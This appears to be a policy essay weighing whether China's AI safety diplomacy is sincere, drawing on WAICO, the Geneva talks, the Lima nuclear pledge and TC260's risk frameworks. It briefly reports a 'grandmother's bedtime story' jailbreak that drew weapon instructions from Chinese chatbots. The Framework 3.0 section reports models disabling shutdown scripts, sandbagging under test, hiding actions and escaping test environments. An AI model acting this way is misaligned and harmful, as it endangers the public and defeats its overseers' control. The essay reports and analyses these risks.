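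The World AI Cooperation Organization's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Togo and Brunei signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). No major Western democracy has joined (Hajdari, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, 2026). China is the only member whose companies train models near the frontier.

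*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the agreement and describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

WAICO's functions are more telling than its aims. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which are WAICO members, lists the functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The three main ones are harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. None is specifically about safety, although safe and ethical AI is among the objectives.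 Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and reducing inequality of access.

After the ratification, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described similar priorities. He said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The official announcements of the signing and the ratification do not mention testing frontier models, reporting AI accidents or working on loss of control.

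They give no budget either. SESEC found that the organization was still settling its leadership and governance in the summer, and Hajdari reports that China is staffing it from its own ministries. The clearest pledge of resources came from Xi, who promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 per country if they all went to the other 37 members.

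In late 2026, WAICO is an organization for spreading AI and writing common technical rules, with safety as a general aspiration. It could still take on a safety function later, since international organizations often acquire tasks that their founders barely mentioned. Standards work can also improve safety if the standards cover how to test dangerous models.

### The argument that standing comes first

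Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese Communist Party's political language, makes the fullest case for reading the proposals as diplomacy. He wrote in late 2025, after an opinion article in *Nature* had urged other governments to join WAICO on the grounds that China led the world in AI governance. Colville thought that scientists dismayed by Washington were seeing what they hoped to see in Beijing.

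His argument begins with documents for a domestic audience. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's first comprehensive AI plan. Colville reads it as presenting a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. At the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, Xi called the technology a "strategic lever" in global competition and spoke of a "lead goose effect", a reference to the bird that flies in front and sets the course for the flock. Colville infers that China's leaders value both AI and AI governance primarily for what they do for China's place in the world.

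Colville notes that Xi presented the 2023 Initiative to Belt and Road partners, and that the 2017 plan had already encouraged Chinese companies to expand abroad through Belt and Road channels. China has since set up AI cooperation frameworks through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, while the province of Guangxi runs a network for Southeast Asia. Colville expected WAICO to follow the same template, promoting Chinese products and the principle that no state should interfere in how another governs. The functions that RCC listed after the signing fit his prediction about Chinese products quite well.

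Colville's last argument concerns cases where safety and strategy conflict. Anyone can download an open model and strip out its safeguards, which is why the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned against releasing frontier models this way. Colville writes that Chinese companies and industry associations knew about the problem but had offered no concrete fixes, and Xi promised other countries more open-source cooperation in November 2025. Colville and his colleagues also tried a well-known trick on two Chinese chatbots, asking for dangerous instructions in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. In about five minutes, they got what they describe as accurate instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. If Beijing feared AI-assisted bioweapons as much as it fears criticism of the Party, its regulators would probably have made companies close such an obvious gap.

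This is a serious argument, but some parts are stronger than others. The evidence from 2017 and 2018 was meant for the right audience, but it predates ChatGPT by at least four years, and few officials in any country were then thinking about catastrophic risk from AI. Wanting to lead in AI was also ordinary. In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and its title does not prove that every later American statement about AI safety was insincere.

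Xi also spoke about risk at the 2018 session. He told officials to study and guard against the dangers of AI, and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". He used almost the same words in Shanghai in July 2026, although AI had by then gone from recognizing faces to doing the work of skilled programmers. The early date gives some support to the view that his concern is sincere. But because the wording barely changed while the danger grew so much, it is weak evidence of what he believes about that danger.

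The chatbot experiment is more recent and more relevant, though it was informal, and Colville's team did not check the recipes in a laboratory. It is also better evidence of the regulators' priorities and competence than of the leadership's beliefs. A government can worry about bioweapons and still fail to test chatbots for them properly. But the same government tests chatbots very thoroughly for political content, so incompetence can't be the whole explanation.

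Colville's most useful evidence may be a commentary that accompanied China's AI risk framework in 2025. In it, an expert whose job was to explain the framework said it was meant to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. That motive is commercial and diplomatic, but it doesn't rule out others, and companies everywhere sell safety as a feature.

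Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China now at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, considers China's stated concern about AI risk performative, according to The Economist ("MAD problem", 9 May 2026). This is a stronger claim than Colville's. A government that puts standing first may still have real worry as a lesser motive, whereas a performance requires none. The multilateral record supports Colville's claim fairly well, but it can't support Fedasiuk's, because a government would hold conferences whether its worry was real or feigned.

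### Inclusion as a safety measure

Chinese officials and commentators see bringing poorer countries into AI governance as part of making AI safe, and they reject the idea that development and safety are alternatives. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argues both that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology and that developing countries have far too small a role in it. Xi made a similar link in Shanghai, saying AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security", as quoted in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

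This has a reasonable safety argument behind it. A downloadable model soon reaches countries that had no say in how its developers tested it and have nobody trained to spot its misuse. A criminal or terrorist group can work from whichever country is least able to stop it. Training officials in those countries therefore protects other countries too, much as disease surveillance in poor countries protects rich ones. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped write than rules set by a group that excluded them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

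The argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If an AI system escapes its operators, it will most likely be one of the most capable models, which only a few companies in the United States and China build. Togo and Brunei have every right to a voice, since they would suffer too, but their membership does not by itself make a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco more careful. WAICO would need some power over China's own developers to do that, and no official account of the agreement mentions any.

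Even for misuse, the benefit depends on what the organization spreads. WAICO promotes open-source AI, so it may deliver capable models to its members faster than it trains people to police them. Nvidia head Jensen Huang, whose argument Hajdari presents alongside China's, says openness improves safety because outsiders can inspect models and build defenses. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips such models run on, but his point about inspection is reasonable. Inspection helps only where people have the skill to do it, so much depends on what Xi's 5,000 trainees learn. The Chinese case becomes much more convincing if they learn to test models, investigate AI-assisted crime and respond to accidents, but WAICO is closer to an export program if they mostly learn to deploy Chinese models in ministries and hospitals.

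### Leadership at a discount

In 2025 the United States largely gave up the diplomatic role that China was seeking. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September, an American official told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI's impacts and risks, over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

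This made it easier for Beijing to lead. When Washington was leading its own resolutions and supporting the safety summits, China had to offer other governments something better to stand out. After 2025 it could look responsible mainly by taking part. Praise that China earned in those years, such as the article in *Nature*, is partly a judgment of the United States. A Chinese proposal from 2025 or 2026 is also weaker evidence of fear than the same proposal would have been in 2023, because China could gain more standing from it with no more effort.

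The American withdrawal also makes China's choices more revealing, because no American delegation was there to weaken WAICO's agreement. Chinese leaders had a good opportunity to propose an international body that tested frontier models or collected reports of AI accidents, and doing so would have won them credit among worried scientists and governments. TheyXinstead built an organization for standards, open-source AI and capacity building, which suggests that they did not badly want such a body.

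The most advanced laboratories are American, which is a good reason for China to address loss of control in direct talks with Washington. Beijing's defenders can also argue that a safety body without the United States would have been pointless. That is partly right, but it doesn't explain why WAICO leaves out China's own models, which its other members will be using and would have good reason to want tested.

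American behavior was no less self-interested. According to a Reuters report cited by Hajdari, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable on July 16, 2026, the day of the signing in Shanghai, telling American diplomats to promote American AI products and argue that building rival systems from scratch was a waste of money. Neither China's offer to developing countries nor the American one was mainly about catastrophic risk.

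### The proposals against the tests

None of the five moves delays a Chinese model. China has to pay for training and for housing and staffing an organization, but it recovers much of that in influence and perhaps in sales. The Economic Daily presents early ratification as proof of "sincere willingness and firm commitment", but it adds little evidence, because a host country that had spent a year promoting its own organization was very unlikely to hesitate over joining.

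The intended audience clearly favors the diplomacy reading. The Initiative, the UN resolution, the Action Plan and WAICO were all aimed at foreigners, and the language on catastrophic risk was strongest in a British-led declaration. China's representatives also changed, from a vice minister of science at Bletchley to the foreign minister, Wang Yi, who signed the WAICO agreement. Foreign ministers normally sign treaties, so this isn't suspicious, but the ministry now speaking for the organization is the one with the least to do with the technology.

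Public diplomacy is meant for foreign audiences, so it offers little evidence of what China does when nobody abroad is watching. China's moves cluster around big events, with the Action Plan and both stages of WAICO timed for the Shanghai conference. WAICO's work between conferences will be a better guide to China's motives once the organization has staff and a program.

The evidence on chips is mixed. Beijing wrote its complaint about technology restrictions into the Initiative, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution without getting any relief. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the competitive reading, because neither text required China to do anything. WAICO doesn't fit that reading very well either, since it neither slows American companies nor trades safety for chips. It may help Chinese companies win users and set standards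 in dozens of countries, which would gradually improve China's position against the United States. Washington offered no restraint in these forums for Beijing to match.

The arithmetic from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this evidence should change an opinion. Suppose a government that mainly wants standing has a 0.6 chance of founding an organization like WAICO, with many members and no stated role in testing frontier models, while a government with either of the other main motives has a 0.3 chance. If each reading starts at one third, the diplomacy reading rises to 0.5 and the other two fall to 0.25. The chance under the sincere-concern reading can't be much lower than 0.3, because a government that fears catastrophic risk also wants allies and influence, and may address its fears elsewhere. China launched its AI safety body, CnAISDA, five months before Li proposed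 WAICO, and held its first government talks with the United States on AI even earlier. Both are better evidence of whether Beijing is afraid than another speech in Shanghai would be.

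## The 2024 Geneva talks and the pledge on nuclear weapons

Washington had to press Beijing for the first government talks on AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, said in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials saw a heated competition over AI and were unhappy about US export controls. They changed their minds because other countries were looking to the two strongest powers for leadership and because they saw little downside to talking. In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to bring their governments' experts together to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

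Gewirtz isn't sure whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". The reasons he gives don't include fear of the technology, so they fit the diplomacy reading best. But he was inferring the other side's motives, and Chinese officials may not have wanted to tell Americans what frightened them.

### Who went to Geneva

The two governments described the agenda differently before they met on May 14, 2024. American officials told reporters on a press call that the talks would be about risk and safety "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that US technology protection policies, which include the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation". The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective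 concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item gave China room to raise chips, but it was probably not a Chinese trick, because an American official had used almost the same phrase on the press call.

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technologies. The Commerce Department also took part. It runs the export controls and housed the new American AI safety institute, so it could have been there to discuss either one.

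The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies. Two of them, the foreign ministry and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, deal with foreign policy. The other four, the science, industry and planning ministries and the CAC, together write much of China's AI policy. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. American officials had expected the planning ministry to co-lead the delegation with the diplomats, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). But the Chinese readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists Yang as the only Chinese chair.

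### What each side said afterwards

The White House said that the two sides had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management" and that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from Chinese state television's CGTN, also described an exchange of views on AI risks. It also reported China's support for the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and China's "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in the field.

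Each government publicized its own complaint but not the other's. Neither mentioned AI-designed weapons, loss of control or any other specific catastrophic risk, although the Americans say they came to discuss such risks.

American accounts of what went wrong differ in severity. McGuire, who led policy on US-China AI issues at the NSC under Biden, writes that Washington sent technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a milder private complaint that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with frontier risks. In the harshest account, reported in The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), people familiar with the talks say the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety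 at all until America lifted its chip controls.

The harshest version is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement, issued the day after the meeting. Governments smooth over bad meetings, and the White House also used the word "candid", which is diplomatic language for disagreement. But the Biden administration had no obvious reason to credit China with an exchange on safety that never took place.

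A diplomat led the Chinese side, but four of the six Chinese bodies were not diplomatic ones, so the claim that China sent diplomats is partly right. It matters whom those four sent, because an official from a ministry's international office may know very little about how to test a model, but neither government published their names. However, the two men leading the American side were also national security and foreign policy officials.

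In the Chinese account, Washington is to blame. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it. The Diplomat noted that on the day of the talks, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including a quadrupling of duties on electric vehicles. That news would have made the account easier for Chinese officials to believe.

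Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, offers a more useful explanation. Chinese participants mostly use "AI safety" for problems they already have, such as chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Many also think that China regulates AI more thoroughly than the United States does, and wonder why Americans keep presenting themselves as leading the conversation. People who see AI safety this way consider chips part of the agenda.

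Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concludes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". This is the most plausible account, because it explains both the American disappointment and the polite readouts. It doesn't entirely excuse Beijing, because a government that was badly frightened of advanced AI in May 2024 would probably have used a rare meeting to find out what the Americans knew, and sent people who could understand the answer. Geneva is therefore modest evidence that catastrophic risk was not yet a priority for the Chinese government as a whole, and much weaker evidence that China was pretending to care.

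According to Geopolitechs, the United States organized a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later and did not invite China.

### The pledge on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their governments must address the risks of AI systems and that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

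It was the first time the two governments had made the nuclear statement together. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained it to reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). When asked about the danger, he said he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start.

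The pledge committed the United States to almost nothing new. Washington had already publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and a national security memorandum from October 2024 had restated that promise as a prohibition, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

China gave up little more than the United States did. Giving a machine the authority to launch would take the country's most important decision away from Xi, and few leaders seem less likely to accept that. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or advise the person deciding. It also includes no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

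In one respect, the pledge could constrain China more than the United States. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, and automated retaliation is one way to address that fear. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose. If Chinese planners ever wanted a similar system with AI in charge, the pledge would be an obstacle, though only a political one.

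Beijing's larger concession may have been the precedent the agreement set. GZERO Media reports that China had resisted nuclear talks for months, and the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* cites earlier reports that Washington was pushing a reluctant China toward this agreement. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan why Beijing had accepted it after refusing to sign a text on AI and nuclear launches at a meeting in Seoul earlier that year. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to Chinese decision-making. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he added. "We had this agreement today." Nobody on the American side has explained what changed in the intervening year.

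The Lowy Institute noticed that the Chinese readout put the pledge in the last sentence of its main body. Han and Yang, reporting in Chinese for Xinhua, kept that line but left out the agreement to address AI risks and the sentence on military AI. Xinhua's English report, which the Chinese Ministry of Commerce reprinted as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same gaps, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) contains the fuller wording. The omissions therefore show that Xinhua's editors did not think AI risk was among the summit's main news, but not that Beijing was hiding its commitments from the Chinese public.

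At the Lima meeting, Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", the American name for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, such as chips. Biden defended the policy, and China joined the nuclear statement anyway. This is a counterexample to the claim that Beijing won't agree to anything on safety until it gets chips, but a small one, because the pledge required so little of China that withholding it would have given Beijing very little bargaining power.

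### McGuire's argument

McGuire calls the pledge sensible and important, but he thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area in which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. He expects no similar restraint elsewhere, and he has relevant experience, since he was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control before he worked on AI at the NSC. His case for the competitive reading has four premises:

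- **Falling behind:** Beijing worries more about losing ground to the United States than about dangerous models in the hands of terrorists or other non-state actors. McGuire puts the Chinese lag at eight months, a gap that he says Beijing believes it can close. He points to chip smuggling and to "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies a rival model's abilities by training on its outputs.
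- **Access to technology:** Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His evidence is Geneva, along with repeated statements by Chinese companies and leaders that export controls are the biggest constraint on China's AI.
- **Distrust of arms control:** Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. Some of these strategists believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire credits with making Washington and Moscow serious.
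- **Compliance:** China has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make.

McGuire concludes that Beijing won't accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits, and would expect the United States to catch it cheating.

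In Gewirtz's account, Beijing was cold at first because of competition and export controls, which supports the premise about falling behind, at least for 2023. But a government that fears falling behind more than it fears catastrophe may still sincerely fear catastrophe. The Economist reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." That month the Treasury announced that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's summit with Xi, and the summit produced a new dialogue. Bessent evidently thought the United States could race and talk about safety at the same time.

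Gewirtz and Sheehan disagreed on the podcast about why Beijing has worried less than Washington about terrorists using AI. Sheehan suggested that China doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorists as the United States does. Gewirtz called this "a bad take". He knows of no government more inclined to plan for the worst than the Party under Xi, and he thinks its relative calm about chemical and biological weapons came from assumptions about what AI could do. Those assumptions may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, more capable models could frighten Beijing without American pressure, but if Sheehan is right, they may do so only if they increase a danger Beijing already fears, such as an attack by the United States.

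McGuire's premise about access to technology is weaker. He writes that China "has long sought such a dialogue", but Gewirtz, who worked in the same White House, remembers having to push for one. If China had seen safety talks as its way to get chips, it should have been eager for them in 2023. Both accounts can be true if Beijing became interested later, or had wanted a broader conversation than Washington offered. But American officials had said before Geneva that the controls were not negotiable, so the Chinese delegation had little reason to expect any relief.

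Gewirtz complicates the premise by pointing out that Chinese AI companies want to buy Nvidia chips, but Chinese regulators have been stopping them because they worry that dependence would give Washington leverage. Beijing may still want the very best chips, or the machines to make its own, but its refusal of some American chips shows that its aims are more complicated than access.

### Why a weaker power distrusts limits

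Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that Beijing distrusts arms control. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* notes that China has consistently refused to negotiate on nuclear arms control, and that its government believes a stronger arsenal will force Washington to treat it as a peer. In February 2026, the United States let its last major nuclear treaty with Russia expire because it did not want limits that left China out. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese observers see arms control as a contest in which each side promotes its own story at the other's expense.

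Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, interprets the distrust differently from McGuire. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a counterpart that has better technology. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers forced China to give up territory and trading rights, and they are wary of deals that could slow China down or lock it into second place.

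This is a reasonable fear even without the history. A limit that applies equally to both sides can lock in the stronger side's lead. If the stronger side breaks the agreement, the weaker one has fewer ways to punish it. Inspections are also riskier for the weaker side because it has more reason to hide how far behind it is. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts make a version of this argument about AI, worrying that joint testing of models would become a way to spy on Chinese companies.

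They also doubt that American promises will last. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. The new administration did lose interest, and Gewirtz recalls Vice President Vance and other senior officials openly mocking AI safety. A Chinese official who had argued for concessions in 2024 would have looked foolish by the following spring.

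A government that feared AI but was behind could refuse limits for the reasons Zhao gives, so the refusal doesn't show whether China's concern is real. If China distrusts limits because it is weaker, McGuire's remedy could deepen that distrust by making China weaker still. China-US Focus also points to diplomatic culture, saying that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, while Chinese officials more often want trust first.

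Cold War history partly supports each man's view. In 1963, when the Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons, it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the hotline agreement that McGuire cites. That supports his view that a weaker power will accept limits once it is scared. But the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China, which was far behind both, denounced the 1963 treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly and exploded its first bomb a year later.

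However, China doesn't always oppose limits when it is behind. It signed the nuclear test ban, for example. Zhao himself argued in a 2020 article, excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment, that arms control could help prevent threats to China's security. His example was the end of the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles, which left China with a larger problem. So neither McGuire's pressure nor Zhao's parity seems strictly necessary. China might agree to a modest limit that plainly helps it. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests one such limit, which would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

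McGuire's claim about compliance is the hardest to assess, because he gives no examples. Neither Gewirtz nor Zhao addresses it. China's record on nuclear and missile exports is mixed rather than simply "poor", but that is enough to justify asking for verification. The Economist reports a separate complaint from American diplomats that Beijing uses dialogue as a political tool. In 2022 it broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Breaking off talks is different from violating a treaty, but it is a good reason to expect that AI talks will be fragile.

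McGuire's last two premises are also in some tension. A government that expected to ignore its commitments would have less reason to fear making them. China's long refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons suggests that it takes binding limits seriously, although it might be refusing because it expects inspectors to catch it cheating.

### What a complaint about chips proves

The Geneva talks are McGuire's main evidence from an actual AI negotiation, so much depends on how to interpret the Chinese complaint about chips. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that Chinese officials "at all levels" object to the chip controls, both publicly and privately, and that nobody should be surprised when Xi does too. Because Chinese officials make this complaint in nearly every meeting with Americans, it can't reveal much about what they thought in Geneva.

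The delegation's complaint about chips does little to distinguish the three readings. Suppose, for illustration, that each reading starts with a probability of one third, and that the chance of a complaint is 0.95 under the sincere-concern and diplomacy readings and 0.98 under the competitive reading. The complaint then raises the probability of the competitive reading from 0.33 to 0.34.

Refusing to discuss safety until the controls are gone would, by contrast, be strong evidence for the competitive reading. If the chance of such a refusal is 0.1 under the sincere-concern reading, 0.15 under the diplomacy reading and 0.5 under the competitive reading, the probability of the competitive reading rises to 0.67. The result therefore depends heavily on whether McGuire's or The Economist's account of Geneva is right. An analyst who gives The Economist's anonymous sources an even chance of being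 right should put the probability of the competitive reading at about 0.5, halfway between the two results.

The Americans also brought a grievance to Geneva, China's misuse of AI, and few people in Washington would accept that as proof that the American delegation wasn't serious about catastrophic risk. Chhabra went on to run national security policy at Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he defended the chip controls by saying "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". His support for the controls doesn't rule out wanting to prevent an AI disaster, and neither does Yang's objection to them.

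A record of what happened after the complaint would be better evidence. If the Chinese officials registered their objection and then answered questions about how their government tests models, the objection was routine. If they returned to chips whenever the Americans raised a specific danger, McGuire's interpretation becomes much stronger. A pattern across several meetings would be even better evidence, because any ministry can misjudge a first meeting and send the wrong people, but sending them again after the Americans had explained what they wanted to discuss would look deliberate. The two governments held no second round in the two years after Geneva, so Beijing never had to decide whether to send the same people again.

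## The government's own risk frameworks and technical standards

Four months after the Geneva talks, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework whose list of risks ended with machines trying to seize control from humans. The committee, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC and has revised the framework every September since. Its main readers are Chinese regulators, engineers and standards writers. Warning them about AI wins China no votes at the UN, so the frameworks are better evidence of official thinking than a speech at Davos. But the CAC also decides which chatbots may launch in China, and the standard it applies to them addresses political speech first.

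### From a future danger to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers 26 risks, and loss of control is the last of them. It describes future systems that could acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take power from people. A table at the end pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, but the only one it lists for loss of control is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have good emergency controls.

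The passages on misuse were more practical. The drafters warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They asked developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and to trace how customers use their systems. They also foresaw AI that finds and exploits software flaws automatically. However, the countermeasure they listed for AI cyberattacks is to stop outsiders from tampering with the model, which would not prevent a customer from using an intact model to attack someone else.

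Version 2.0 of the framework appeared on September 15, 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth, and that it included perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgment that ordinary training gives a model some knowledge of weapons. The drafters worried that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through models that look up documents as they answer. Their remedy, excluding sensitive data from training, was already in version 1.0. To address loss of control, they added an appendix that calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

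The second version also added a category for the wider social effects of AI, such as job losses, and a scale for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. But the second version's advice on loss of control is less detailed than a manual, because it doesn't explain who would shut a model down or what would happen if the model interfered with the shutdown.

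Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk that he asked some of the people involved what the changes meant. They told him that these safety issues were on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about them. The answer is believable because someone trying to impress a foreign researcher would have claimed more.

In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and raises the question of whether its pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework calls for research on shared norms for "catastrophic risks" and includes threats to human survival among the dangers that require prompt action.

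They also moved misbehaving models close to the front of the list, among AI's technical flaws. The 2024 version had put uncontrollable AI at the end, under ethics. A boxed passage describes incidents reported in the industry. Some models disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and some broke out of their test environments into real external systems to improve their scores. The drafters acknowledge that such behavior makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. It also undermines the one-click control of version 2.0, which is of little use if a model can rewrite the shutdown script.

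This level of detail is some evidence of real concern, because a government that wanted only to look responsible could have satisfied most foreign readers by repeating its line about human control. Under the competitive reading, Chinese warnings should dwell on American laboratories, but the passage names no company or country. The box is good evidence that TC260's experts follow the research, but summarizing other people's reports takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of how much their superiors care.

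Cyberattacks are now a separate category. The drafters write that an attacker can carry out a complex operation by giving instructions in plain language, and that defenses built on fixed rules may fail. They also describe agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that start hacking to complete a legitimate job. Part of this probably reflects the shock of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capabilities alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that May that he had heard conflicting accounts of the Chinese reaction. Some of his contacts thought officials saw Mythos as another familiar cyber problem, while others found them badly shaken.

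Officials have been vaguer in public about biological weapons. The day after TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that someone would use AI to make them. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the framework and promised to prevent misuse, but he didn't name any measures against bioweapons. He may not have known of any, since his job has little to do with the subject.

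### What the frameworks require of developers

None of the three versions is binding. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes Chinese AI policy as layers that run from binding regulations to softer measures, and the frameworks are among the softer measures. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, says that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products.

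The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. They point out that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0 of China's framework, and invited organizations to help write a standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0. But the first of the planned standards to take effect were about labeling AI-generated content, which helps against fraud and fake news but doesn't stop anyone from making a pathogen.

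Version 1.0 included one idea that could have burdened developers. It proposed registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and requiring safeguards at every stage from design to maintenance, but didn't specify the threshold. Geopolitechs wrote a year later that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since its regulation of generative AI, and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. Version 3.0 still describes promoting innovation as the first priority, and favors regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology and make mistakes under supervision.

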